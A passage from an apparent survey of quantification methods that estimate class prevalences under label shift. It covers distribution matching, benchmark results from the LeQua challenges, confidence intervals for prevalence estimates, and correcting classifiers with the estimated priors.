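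They also built a version for data streams that updates the estimate after each item instead of processing the whole batch in every round. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the batch version reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and estimated proportions by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods, and the streaming version reduced it by up to 12%. The faster updates make the streaming estimates less precise.

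## What is gained by matching whole distributions?

Garg and colleagues attributed EM's advantage over the adjusted count to the detail in its scores. Distribution matching uses that detail differently, by finding the mixture of source classes that best reproduces the target data.

Under label shift, the target distribution of any quantity Z computed from the features is a sum of the source classes' distributions, weighted by the new prevalences:

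Q(Z) = Σ_y q(y) · P(Z ∣ Y = y)

This is the mixture equation, which generalizes the earlier matrix equation for features with finitely many values. Only the prevalences are unknown. If Z is a yes-or-no label, there is one equation with one unknown, and the adjusted count solves it exactly. If Z takes many values, there are more equations than unknowns. Because of sampling error, usually no mixture satisfies all of them, so a method has to look for the closest one. The method must specify what Z is, how to represent its distribution and how to measure closeness.

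| Method | What it matches | Representation | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDx | Features | One histogram per feature | Hellinger distance, averaged over features |
| HDy | Scores | Histogram | Hellinger distance |
| DyS | Scores | Histogram | Chosen by testing, often Topsøe divergence |
| KDEy | Class probabilities | Smooth density | Several, including likelihood |
| Kernel mean matching | Features | Average in a kernel space | Ordinary distance between averages |

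### Matching histograms of scores

González-Castro and colleagues introduced HDy in 2013. It makes one histogram of the scores of source positives, one for source negatives and one for the target. It then tries prevalences between 0 and 1, mixes the two source histograms in each proportion, and returns the prevalence whose mixture is closest to the target histogram. If mₖ and tₖ are the shares of the mixture and of the target in bin k, the Hellinger distance is

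HD = √(1 − Σₖ √(mₖ · tₖ))

It is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common.

Take the classifier with four scores from the previous section, and suppose that 1,000 target items are distributed as in the fourth column:

| Score | Source positives | Source negatives | Target | Mixture at 9.5% | Mixture at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 70% | 2% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 15.6% |
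| 0.71 | 20% | 8% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.29 | 8% | 20% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 70% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 56.4% |

The Hellinger distance is 0.049 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.023 at 9.5% and 0.085 at 20%. HDy's estimate is 9.5%, where the distance is smallest. The adjusted count uses only the share of items with a score above 0.5, which is 19%, and gives 11.3%. The two estimates differ because the target has unexpectedly many items with a score of 0.71. Such items are only weak evidence of a positive, and HDy can take this into account.

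The original HDy repeated the procedure with 10 to 110 bins, in steps of 10, and returned the median of the eleven estimates. Maletzke and colleagues criticised this in 2019, arguing that the best number of bins is usually below 20. Their framework, DyS, treats both the number of bins and the measure of closeness as settings to choose by testing. The Topsøe divergence, which sums the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two histograms from their average, often did best. In the example above, the choice of measure hardly matters, since maximum likelihood on the same histograms also gives 9.5%.

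### More than two classes

HDy was designed for two classes. The simplest extension estimates each class against all the others and rescales the results, but this violates the label shift assumption. If colds become more common relative to allergies, the mix of symptoms in the "not flu" group changes, even though each illness still causes the same symptoms.

Another extension makes a separate histogram of the predicted probabilities for each class. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, point out that this loses the relations between classes. Suppose a classifier gives three patients in each of two clinics these probabilities of flu, a cold and an allergy:

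| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Second patient | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Third patient | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |

In both clinics, the values for each illness are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so all the histograms are the same. But the likely flu patient in clinic A might instead have a cold, while the likely flu patient in clinic B might instead have an allergy. A joint histogram would preserve this difference, but with 28 classes and a modest number of bins it would need more than 23 million cells, nearly all empty.

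KDEy, the method that Moreo and colleagues proposed, uses kernel density estimation instead. It places a small bell curve on each source item's list of probabilities and averages the curves within each class, which gives a smooth density fₖ for class k. A setting called the bandwidth controls the width of the curves. One version minimises the Hellinger distance, which it has to approximate by random sampling. Another uses a divergence with an exact formula. A third minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the same as maximising the likelihood:

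Σᵢ log Σₖ q(k) · fₖ(s(xᵢ))

Like EM, this version maximises a likelihood. EM treats the scores as probabilities, whereas this version estimates each class's score distribution from source data. It therefore does not need calibrated scores in principle, but it does need enough source items in each class to estimate a density.

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but a bell curve centred near either limit extends past it. With two classes, a curve centred on a score of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.05 places 42% of its mass above 1. Confident classifiers produce many such scores. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) therefore measure distances between the logarithms of probability ratios. On this scale, 0.98 and 0.99 (odds of 49 and 99) are much farther apart than 0.50 and 0.51.

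Logarithms become infinite when a probability is 0, so the 2026 method first moves every list of probabilities slightly towards equal shares. It can also return a probability distribution over the possible prevalences instead of a single estimate. On 42 datasets of text, tables and images, it was competitive with the best existing methods and often better than the original KDEy.

### Matching features without a classifier

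Kernel mean matching does not use a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for distant ones. Using this kernel is equivalent to turning each item x into a vector Φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions, where the inner product of two vectors is the similarity of the items. The method averages these vectors within each source class and over the target, then finds the class proportions for which the mixture of class averages is closest to the target average.

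Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, showed that the adjusted count works in the same way. If Φ(x) records only the classifier's label, the closest mixture has the proportions given by the adjusted count, except that they cannot be negative.

Comparing every pair of items is slow, so they approximated the Gaussian kernel with a limited number of random features. For two datasets of five million points with five features each, the approximation took less than a second, compared with almost two minutes for the exact method. They chose the kernel's width σ from the source data alone, picking the value that made the class averages most distinct.

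*Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) objects that matching feature distributions is a technique borrowed from covariate shift. Under label shift, only the class proportions are unknown, so the paper proposes matching class probabilities instead. However, matching features has an advantage when the target contains items that belong to no known class.

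### Items from no known class

Suppose every patient has exactly one symptom. Of flu patients, 90% have a cough and 10% a headache, while 10% of cold patients have a cough and 90% a headache. In the target, 8% of patients have flu, 72% have colds and 20% have a new disease that causes a rash. So 14.4% of target patients have a cough, 65.6% a headache and 20% a rash.

- A classifier that labels coughs and rashes as flu finds 34.4% flu, and the adjusted count turns this into 30.5%.
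- Matching the shares of all three symptoms, with flu and colds forced to add up to 100%, gives 18% flu.
- If they may add up to less than 100%, the best match is 8% flu and 72% colds, which is correct, and 20% of patients remain unassigned.

Dussap and colleagues call the last version soft matching. It works here because the rash has nothing in common with the known diseases. Their guarantee covers partial overlap as well. With high probability, the distance between the estimated and true proportions is at most a sampling error, which vanishes as the datasets grow, plus

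‖Φ₀ projected onto the space of the known classes‖ / √λ

where Φ₀ is the average vector of the unknown items and λ is small if the known classes are hard to tell apart. The numerator measures how far the unknown items resemble mixtures of known ones. With a Gaussian kernel, it is close to 0 if they lie far from every known class. The adjusted count has no such protection, because its classifier must give every item a known label. Nor does the guarantee help much if the unknown items look like known ones, and as the bound stands, this term is no smaller when there are only a few of them.

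Simulations with five known classes matched the theory. Dussap and colleagues included up to 30% unknown items in the target. Soft matching with a Gaussian kernel was clearly the best of four methods when these items were spread over the whole range of the data or formed a distant group, but not when they lay among the known classes. They then used blood samples in which experts had sorted the cells into ten types, and removed one type at a time from the source. The method was again more robust than the others, especially when the missing type was common. They made each comparison within one laboratory, because samples from different laboratories varied too much for label shift to be plausible.

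Maximum likelihood may also be more robust than it looks. *Robust label shift quantification* (2025) derives estimators meant to withstand outliers and contamination and finds that they coincide with maximum likelihood.

### Choosing a few good equations

Each function of the features gives one linear equation when we average it over both sides of the mixture equation. We can therefore choose one good function per class instead of matching a whole distribution. Friedman proposed two ways to choose these functions in a 2014 talk, and Tasche analysed both in 2024.

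The method now called Friedman's method checks whether each item's probability of belonging to a class exceeds a cut-off, that class's source prevalence, then solves the equations for the shares of items above the cut-off. With two classes, this is Forman's Max rule applied to source probabilities. It had beaten EM in some comparisons on real data, which surprised Tasche because both methods seem to depend on the same probabilities. His explanation is that Friedman's method only requires knowing which side of the cut-off an item falls on, and a classifier trained with suitable error costs can learn this directly, without estimating probabilities.

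The second method, DeBias, corrects the average score. If the scores are correct source probabilities, their average in the target is

average score = r · q + (1 − r) · p, where r = variance of the source scores / [p(1 − p)]

So the average score lies between the old prevalence and the new one, and r is the fraction of that distance it has moved from the old one. In the running example, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, their variance is 0.16 and r is 0.64. At a true prevalence of 10%, the average score is 0.244, and solving for q gives 0.5 + (0.244 − 0.5) / 0.64 = 10%. Tasche proved that DeBias is identical to probabilistic adjusted count with unlimited data, though the two can differ on finite samples.

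The table applies his variance formulas to the four-score classifier to show how much precision these shortcuts lose, with a source prevalence of 15%, 1,000 target items and known source distributions. The entries are standard errors in percentage points.

| True prevalence | Friedman | DeBias | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

In large samples, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood, and DeBias equals it when prevalence has not changed.

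### What no method can beat

The table leaves out the error that comes from a limited source sample. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, proved a lower bound that includes it. With two classes, n labelled source items and m unlabelled target items, every method has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

constant · max(1/n, 1/m)

The smaller sample sets the limit, so a shortage of labelled items holds back every method, not only BBSE.

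The ratio estimator, a simple method, already attains this rate. It replaces the score in the formula for probabilistic adjusted count with any function g of the features, and clips estimates to the range from 0 to 1. Vaz and colleagues proved that its mean squared error is at most another constant times max(1/n, 1/m) if the two class averages of g are at least a minimum distance apart and g does not vary too much. Clipping is essential to the proof because the denominator, the measured difference between the class averages, can come so close to 0 that the unclipped estimate has infinite variance.

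Matching whole distributions can therefore reduce the error by a constant factor, but it cannot make the error shrink faster as data accumulate. In the table above, at a prevalence of 90%, maximum likelihood has about 30% less variance than Friedman's method, which is equivalent to having 1.4 times as many target items. A well-chosen g can achieve some of the same gain. Vaz and colleagues' formula gives a smaller error for functions whose class averages are far apart and whose values vary little within each class, and they used a kernel method to search for such a function.

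They also extended the estimator to cases where someone has labelled a few target items. The share of positives among these is a second estimate of q, and the best combination weights each estimate by the other's mean squared error. If both are equally accurate, combining them reduces the typical error by about 30%. Another extension estimates how prevalence varies with another variable, such as the share of favourable reviews of a product over time.

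### Training on whole samples

A neural network can also learn to quantify directly, from samples labelled only with their class proportions. Such data exist where individual labels are secret or unavailable, as with election results by district or disease rates by postcode. *Quantification using Permutation-Invariant Networks based on Histograms* (Pérez-Mon, del Coz and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such network, HistNetQ. It turns each item into a list of learned features, makes a histogram of each feature over the whole sample, and predicts the proportions from the histograms. The order of the items does not affect the histograms, so it does not affect the prediction. Training can minimise whichever measure of error suits the application.

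A sample of 1,000 items counts as only one training example, so the network needs many samples. Pérez-Mon and colleagues created extra samples by joining random halves of two existing ones and labelling the result with the average of the two samples' proportions. If one sample has 20% positives and the other 40%, the new label is 30%. This label is approximate, because a random half may not have the same proportions as its sample, but the error was typically much smaller than that of a good quantifier.

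If individual labels are available, researchers can simulate as many samples as they like. They usually draw class proportions at random, with every combination equally likely, then draw items from each class to match, which creates label shift by design. In principle, a network trained on samples with other kinds of shift can learn to handle those instead, so the method does not have to rely on label shift. But choosing the training samples still means assuming which shifts will occur, and nothing guarantees good estimates under a shift that the samples do not contain.

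Even for label shift, the simulated samples may not cover what happens in use. With 28 classes, the usual procedure gives one class more than half of the items in only about one in five million samples. The training data will therefore almost never include an outbreak in which one disease dominates.

The simulated samples improve accuracy substantially. In *Quantification via Gaussian Latent Space Representations*, Pérez-Mon, del Coz and González (2025) replaced the separate histograms with bell curves that cover several features at once, for much the same reason as KDEy. They trained their network, GMNet, on 700 samples of 1,000 Amazon reviews each, drawn from 28 product categories. Adding simulated samples reduced its average relative error from 0.88 to 0.71. The test samples also had label shift, so the experiment favoured training on that kind of shift.

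GMNet beat EM and the other traditional methods in that test, but it had also learned from far more reviews, because the traditional methods could train only on 20,000 individually labelled ones. When Pérez-Mon and colleagues obtained the labels of the reviews in the samples and gave them to all methods, the traditional methods did very well with 100,000 labelled reviews. GMNet needed about 200,000 to become competitive with the best of them, and kept improving with more.

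## How accurate and how certain are the estimates?

A quantifier gives one estimate for a whole set of items, so a labelled test set of 5,000 items tests it only once, whereas a classifier is tested on every item. Researchers therefore draw many smaller samples from the labelled data, hide the labels, and compare each estimate with the sample's true proportions. Which method performs best can depend on how they draw the samples and measure the error.

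### Drawing the test samples

Researchers usually test the estimates with the artificial prevalence protocol. They choose a prevalence, then draw positives and negatives at random in that proportion. A typical two-class test uses several samples at each of 21 prevalences, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%.

Such a grid becomes impractical with more classes. Esuli, Moreo and colleagues (2022), in *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022*, calculated that steps of 5% give 231 combinations for three classes, 10,626 for five and more than 10 million for ten. For LeQua, a public challenge for quantification methods, they instead drew the proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, which makes every combination equally likely.

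With many classes, this kind of sampling tests some sizes of shift much more than others. *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2024) reports that with 28 classes, most samples in the second LeQua challenge had a moderate amount of shift, and very few had a very small or very large amount.

An alternative is the natural prevalence protocol, which uses groups of items that naturally belong together, such as all the reviews of one product. The class proportions vary as much as they do in reality, and the features within each class may vary too.

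One objection to testing on artificial prevalences is that many of them would never occur. No month's reviews of a popular product are 95% negative, yet a test with evenly spread prevalences gives that case the same weight as any other. The usual reply is that the protocol tests robustness. A quantifier is most useful when prevalence has shifted unexpectedly, and natural samples may contain few such cases.

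The reply justifies testing extreme prevalences, but not choosing a method by its average error over all the prevalences tested. Someone who expects a prevalence between 2% and 10% should compare methods in that range. The artificial protocol also creates label shift by design, which favours methods that assume it.

### Relative error

Relative error gives more weight to mistakes on rare classes than absolute error does. It divides each class's error by that class's true prevalence, then averages over the n classes:

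relative error = (1/n) · Σ_y |q̂(y) − q(y)| / q(y)

An estimate of 51% for a true prevalence of 50% has an absolute error of 0.01, and so does an estimate of 2% for a true prevalence of 1%. The relative error, averaged over the two classes, is 0.02 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second, where the estimate is off by 100% for the rare class and 1% for the common class.

The formula divides by zero if a class is absent from the sample, so LeQua's organisers add a small constant to every true and estimated share, then rescale the shares to add up to 1. The constant is 1/(2m) for a sample of m items, or 0.002 for 250 items. If a 250-item sample contains no positives and their estimated share is 2%, the relative error is about 5.

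A few samples in which a class has almost disappeared can dominate the average relative error. The winning entry in the two-class task of LeQua 2024 had a mean relative error of 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.270, so its typical error was well below the mean. Rankings by relative error therefore depend heavily on how methods perform on those few samples.

### Twenty-four methods on forty datasets

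Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 methods on 40 datasets in more than five million runs. In the main experiments, every method that needed a classifier used the same logistic regression, so differences between classifiers could not affect the results. With two classes, the training prevalence ranged from 5% to 90% and the test prevalence from 0% to 90%. The training set made up between 10% and 70% of the data.

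They also tested most of the methods on the 17 datasets that had three to five classes. The table shows average errors in percentage points. Schumacher and colleagues add up the absolute errors of all classes, and the table halves their totals. Halving gives the ordinary error |q̂ − q| when there are two classes, and the share of items that would have to change class to make the estimate correct when there are more.

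| Method | Two classes | Three to five classes | Treatment of several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's method | 5.1 | 15.5 | Jointly |
| Median sweep | 5.3 | 22.3 | One at a time |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 5.4 | 14.5 | Jointly |
| DyS | 5.6 | 22.9 | One at a time |
| EM | 6.7 | 14.2 | Jointly |
| Energy distance | 7.0 | 14.4 | Jointly |
| Adjusted count | 13.9 | 31.0 | One at a time |
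| Classify and count | 26.5 | 34.8 | Jointly |

(Energy distance is a form of distribution matching that compares the distances between items and does not need a classifier.)

With two classes, median sweep, DyS and Forman's Max rule had the best average ranks. Friedman's method had the lowest average error but was rarely the best on any one dataset. Median sweep was the best on most datasets but failed badly on one. The choice between these two depends on whether a user cares more about typical performance or about avoiding large errors.

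The adjusted count did much worse than its variants, mostly because of its cut-off. Max, which applies the same correction at a better cut-off, had an average error of about 6 points, compared with 14 for the adjusted count.

The ranking changed with more than two classes. Median sweep and DyS estimated each class against all the others, which violates the label shift assumption, and they had much larger errors than the methods that estimate all classes together. Schumacher and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running probabilistic adjusted count both ways. Its average error was 14.5 points when it estimated all classes together and 23.8 points when it estimated them one at a time.

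Larger shifts made nearly all methods less accurate, especially those without a correction. Small training sets somewhat changed how the methods ranked. When the training set was 10% of the data, EM and energy distance held up best with several classes, and probabilistic adjusted count lost much of its advantage.

Schumacher and colleagues then tuned the classifiers on the 24 datasets with at most 10,000 items. With two classes, tuning made little difference to most methods and seemed to make the best ones slightly worse. With more than two classes, it helped, especially for EM and Friedman's method.

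A smaller comparison supports the idea that no method is best everywhere. In the proceedings edited by Bunse and colleagues, Gomes, Zalewski and Maletzke tested eleven two-class methods on 100 datasets, using samples of 100 items. The eleven methods did not include EM. DyS had the best average rank of any single method, but the median of five randomly chosen methods did equally well. Gomes and colleagues also trained a model to recommend a method from a dataset's characteristics. On 83 of the 100 datasets, the recommended method was either the best or not significantly worse than the best.

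### The LeQua challenges

In LeQua 2022, six teams estimated the class proportions in samples of Amazon reviews. The classes were positive and negative in two subtasks, and 28 product categories in the other two. Each subtask had 5,000 test samples with artificial prevalences, and the organisers ranked the entries by relative error.

Each subtask had a different winner. The organisers' own version of EM never came first but was always near the top, and they concluded that it was very hard to beat. On one two-class subtask, EM had a mean absolute error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for classify and count and 32 for using the training prevalence as the estimate. Replacing word counts with features from the language model RoBERTa lowered the relative error of five methods and raised that of four.

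LeQua 2024 again used Amazon reviews, but added star ratings and a second kind of shift to the earlier two tasks. The table shows the official error measure for the best entry and for the organisers' baselines.

| Method | Two classes | 28 classes | Star ratings | Two classes, mixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.098 | 0.92 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| KDEy | 0.102 | 1.20 | 0.069 | 0.118 |
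| Histogram matching | 0.107 | 1.27 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| EM | 0.111 | 1.16 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 0.134 | 1.19 | 0.124 | 0.289 |
| Adjusted count | 0.164 | 1.35 | 0.119 | 0.262 |
| Classify and count | 0.98 | 2.31 | 0.080 | 1.12 |
| Probabilistic count | 1.27 | 2.68 | 0.067 | 1.46 |

In the first task, 78% of the training reviews were positive, while the test samples covered the full range of prevalences. The best entry combined DyS estimates from several classifiers, but KDEy and EM were not significantly worse, each with a mean absolute error of about 2 percentage points. The organisers call this problem almost solved, which is fair as long as the shift is label shift and the classifier is good.

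Median sweep's results show how much the classifier matters. The original method did so well in Schumacher and colleagues' tests, but a refined version came only eighth in this task. The team that entered it had found in its own tests that sweep methods did better than EM and DyS with weak classifiers and worse with strong ones. Schumacher and colleagues often used small or lopsided training sets, which produce weak classifiers.

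With 28 classes, the lowest relative error was 0.92, so on average an estimate was off by almost the full size of the class. The lowest absolute error was 1.3 percentage points per class, more than a third of the average class's 3.6% share of a sample.

GMNet, the neural network that learns from whole samples, had the lowest relative error in this task, but its mean absolute error was 2.1 percentage points, higher than the 1.7 points of classify and count. Its designers had trained it to minimise relative error, which probably explains the difference. Underestimating a class can never cause a relative error above 1, but overestimating a rare class can cause a much larger one. A network can therefore lower its relative error by keeping its estimates low for classes it is uncertain about and assigning the remainder to common classes, though this increases its absolute error.

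The star-rating task used natural prevalences. Each of the 5,000 test samples contained 200 reviews of one product, and teams estimated the shares of one to five stars. The error is larger the further an estimate misplaces reviews along the scale. Reporting 10% of the reviews as five-star when they were one-star gives an error of 0.1, and reporting them as two-star gives one of 0.025.

Probabilistic count, the worst baseline in the other three tasks, was the best baseline here and came third overall, while EM came ninth. The organisers attribute this to smaller changes in prevalence between products. When prevalence has changed little, a method that leans towards the training prevalence has little bias, so correcting it mainly adds noise. Neighbouring star ratings are also hard to tell apart, which amplifies that noise.

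Because most products have high ratings, the organisers also calculated the error with equal weight given to products with low, medium and high average ratings. Probabilistic count still had a lower error than EM (0.090 against 0.109), but the organisers' test found no significant difference between any method and the best one on this measure.

The fourth task combined label shift with covariate shift. In training, 90% of the reviews were about books and 10% about electronics, and the test samples varied both this mix and the share of positive reviews. EM had the lowest absolute error, 2.0 percentage points, about the same as in the task without covariate shift. But the added shift may have been mild, because the features came from a language model that mainly captured whether a review was positive rather than its topic. Probabilistic count did very badly because prevalence changed as well,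 although researchers usually consider it robust to covariate shift.

In these comparisons, uncorrected counts do badly whenever prevalence changes a lot. The best corrected methods differ little with two classes, but the choice matters more with many classes, where the best method depends on whether the user cares about relative or absolute error. If prevalence usually stays close to its training value, a correction may not be worth the noise it adds.

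### Two samples, two kinds of noise

A benchmark's average error does not show how far off a particular estimate may be. That requires an interval that accounts for the noise in both the target sample and the labelled sample.

An interval's width also depends on whether it is for the prevalence in the sample or in the population the sample came from. Suppose a perfect classifier finds 125 positives among 250 patients. The prevalence among those patients is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate for the whole region they came from, 50% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. An epidemiologist usually wants the interval for the region, while a company that has collected every comment about its product may want the interval for just those comments.

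### Three ways to calculate an interval

An HIV survey analysed by Edwards and colleagues illustrates the main methods. Of 225 women, 12 tested positive, and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%. The weak point in the correction was the false positive rate, which was based on one false positive among 32 uninfected women.

A large-sample interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −4.8% to 9.7%. The data are therefore compatible both with no infections and with a prevalence almost twice the uncorrected 5.3%.

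The bootstrap simulates repeating the study by drawing new samples of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval. In the HIV example, 36% of the new samples have no false positives among the 32 uninfected women, and 26% have two or more, which usually makes the estimate negative. The bootstrap works with any quantifier, as long as it resamples both the labelled and the target data.

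Both methods can greatly understate uncertainty when errors are rare. If the validation study had found no false positives, every bootstrap sample would also contain none, and the large-sample formula would treat the false positive rate as exactly 0. The large-sample interval would then be 2.5% to 8.8%, which excludes a prevalence of zero even though 32 correct results do not prove that the test never gives a false positive.

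A Bayesian interval avoids this by starting from a prior distribution for each unknown quantity and updating it with the data. If every false positive rate is equally likely beforehand, finding no false positives among 32 women would give a 95% interval of 0.1% to 10.6% for that rate. The one false positive observed gives 0.7% to 15.8%. The survey's 5.3% share of positive tests lies well inside both intervals, so all 12 positive tests could have been false. A Bayesian analysis includes this uncertainty in the prevalence estimate and never gives a negative value. But with so little data, the result also depends on the prior.

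### Width and coverage

A good interval is narrow but still contains the true prevalence as often as it should. A 90% interval should contain it in about 90% of repeated studies, and the share of studies in which it actually does is called its coverage.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* proposes a Bayesian method called Precise Quantifier (PQ) and compares it with eleven others. PQ sorts the classifier's scores into eight bins and estimates the prevalence together with each class's distribution over the bins, so its intervals include the uncertainty from both samples. One of the eleven, a Bayesian version of the adjusted count, also provides its own intervals. The other ten get theirs from the bootstrap.

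The simulations drew scores from two overlapping bell curves, with varying distances between them. PQ had the narrowest 90% intervals without losing coverage when the classifier separated the classes well (an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.86) or when there were more than half as many labelled items as target items. EM with vector scaling was second. PQ's intervals were also usually the narrowest on real data, which included HIV antibody resistance, product reviews and LeQua samples, except on two review datasets with 250 labelled and 1,000 target items, where EM's were at least as narrow. EM's estimates were often slightly closer to the truth than PQ's.

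PQ's advantage is probably due partly to its intervals being for the prevalence in the target sample itself. The bootstrap resamples the target items, so its intervals also include the chance variation between that sample and the population. With a perfect classifier, 250 target items and a prevalence of 50%, a 90% bootstrap interval would still extend about 5 percentage points in each direction, while PQ's would shrink almost to nothing. This difference is largest when the classifier is strong and the target sample is small, which are the conditions in which PQ did best. The tests scored every interval against the prevalence in the sample, so they do not show that PQ would be better for estimating the prevalence in a population.

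PQ gives each bin the same number of labelled items, which is useful for other methods too. With bins of equal width, shifting all the scores towards the positive class crowded the items into a few bins, and the intervals from PQ, HDy and DyS became wider and contained the truth less often. With PQ's bins, the shift had no effect because it did not change the order of the scores. Using 16 or 32 bins instead of 8 helped little and sometimes reduced coverage.

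Errors and intervals also shrank as the classifier improved in the simulations, which ranged from classes that overlap heavily to classes that are almost separate. Tuning often changes a classifier only slightly, which may explain why Schumacher and colleagues found that it hardly helped with two classes. A better source of information, such as an additional medical test, can therefore improve the estimates much more than tuning the same classifier.

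### A few labels from the target

All of these intervals assume that label shift holds. If the false positive rate in the running example rises from 10% to 20% in the target while the true prevalence is 10%, the adjusted count converges to 21%, and the interval narrows around that wrong value as the data grow.

A few labelled target items can protect against changes in the classifier's error rates. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (Fiksel, Datta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for verbal autopsies, where a classifier trained in one country may make different errors in another. The method estimates the error rates from the labelled target items and the frequencies of the predicted labels from the many unlabelled ones, then solves for the prevalence in a single Bayesian calculation.

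Estimating prevalence requires both labelled and unlabelled data. If a classifier labels 18% of target items positive, the prevalence could be 10% if its false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, or 18% if it makes no errors. Only labelled items can distinguish these cases, because the unlabelled items fit both equally well.

The labelled items do not have to contain the classes in the right proportions. For example, doctors may know the true cause only for deaths in hospital, where the mix of causes differs from that in the community. The method requires only that each cause produces the same symptoms in both places. This is still a label shift assumption, but between two groups from the same population instead of two countries. It could fail in some cases, such as when people with severe symptoms are more likely to reach a hospital.

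Fiksel and colleagues also allow the true labels to be uncertain. If a doctor thinks a death was 70% likely to be from pneumonia and 30% likely to be from malaria, the method can use those probabilities directly. It can also use the classifier's full probabilities, and it can combine several classifiers without a poor one spoiling the result. It assumes only that the average of the classifier's probabilities within each class is the same for labelled and unlabelled items, so it does not need a complete model of how those probabilities vary. Fiksel and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the estimates converge to the truth and the intervals can have the right coverage in large samples.

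A small labelled sample still limits precision. Suppose that, in the running example, 50 labelled target items include 5 positives and 45 negatives. With another 1,000 unlabelled items, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the adjusted count a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the 50 items are a random sample of the target, the direct count of 10% positive has a standard error of only 4.2 points, so it should at least be part of the estimate, as in the combined estimator of Vaz and colleagues. If they are not a random sample, the direct count may be badly biased, and the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled items become essential.

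## Does an estimated prevalence improve the classifier?

An estimate q̂ of the new prevalence can improve predictions in two ways. Users can keep the classifier and correct its outputs with Bayes' rule, or they can retrain it on source examples weighted by q̂(y) / p(y). Correcting the outputs takes one multiplication per class. Retraining takes far more computation, and the effect of the weighting often fades in neural networks. Either way, errors in q̂ carry over to the predictions.

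### How errors in the estimate carry over

Suppose the true prevalence in the running example is 10% but the estimate is 15%. For an item labelled positive, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.15 / 0.85 = 1.59 instead of 1, so the probability is 61% instead of 50%. For an item labelled negative, the odds are also 1.59 times too high, but the probability only rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

Calibration errors behave similarly. Flores and colleagues show that the correction leaves an error in a score's log-odds unchanged, but may increase or reduce the error in the probability. If the classifier gives a score of 0.95 when the correct score is 0.9, the corrected probability is 68% instead of 50%, so the error grows from 5 percentage points to 18. If the prevalence is also wrongly estimated at 15%, the two errors multiply and the corrected probability is 77%.

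Correcting with a poor estimate can be worse than not correcting. Correction reduces the error in the odds only if the odds of q̂ are closer to the true odds, as a ratio, than the odds of p are. When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, any estimate between 1.2% and 50% is an improvement. When it falls only to 45%, the estimate has to be between 40% and 50%. With 1,000 target items and known error rates, the adjusted count from the running example's classifier falls in that narrower range about 99% of the time. The adjusted count from the weak classifier, with a tpr of 0.55 and an fpr of 0.45, falls in it only about a quarter of the time.

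Decisions tolerate more error in the estimated prevalence, as long as each item stays on the right side of the cut-off. The earlier classifier gives scores of 0.97, 0.71, 0.29 and 0.03. At a true prevalence of 10%, only the items that scored 0.97 are labelled positive after correction, and accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Any estimate from 3% to 28% gives the same labels. But if the true prevalence is 45%, an estimate of 25% lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%.

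Correcting a classifier with a perfect prevalence estimate can still make some measures worse. In the first case, correction lowers the true positive rate from 90% to 70% and balanced accuracy from 90% to 84%. The uncorrected classifier is better for someone who cares equally about both classes, however rare one of them is.

Prevalence estimates below 0 or above 1 cannot be used in Bayes' rule, and an estimate of exactly 0 rules out a class regardless of an item's features. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) avoids negative values by choosing the class proportions that make the observed label counts most likely. A second version of the method adds a prior that favours proportions well above zero. Using what they identified as best practice raised accuracy by 1.1% for a classifier trained on images from the web and by 3.4% for one that identifies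 plant species.

### Retraining with weighted examples

Weighted retraining relies on the fact that, under label shift, a classifier's average loss in the target equals a weighted average of its losses in the source:

average target loss = average source loss, with each item weighted by w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

In the running example, the weights are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, so an error on a negative counts nine times as much as an error on a positive.

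If the classifier's source probabilities are correct, adjusting its outputs for the new prevalence gives the best possible decisions, so retraining cannot improve on them. Retraining with class weights can help when the model is too simple to fit the data. For example, a straight boundary between two curved classes has to misclassify some items, and the weights determine which errors training avoids first.

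As Sipka and colleagues point out, the classifier has to be retrained for every new prevalence. Retraining also requires the original training data, which a hospital that bought its classifier may not have. Alexandari and colleagues found that correcting calibrated outputs with EM's estimates worked better than retraining with weights from BBSE or its regularised version, RLLS.

### Shrinking the weights when data are few

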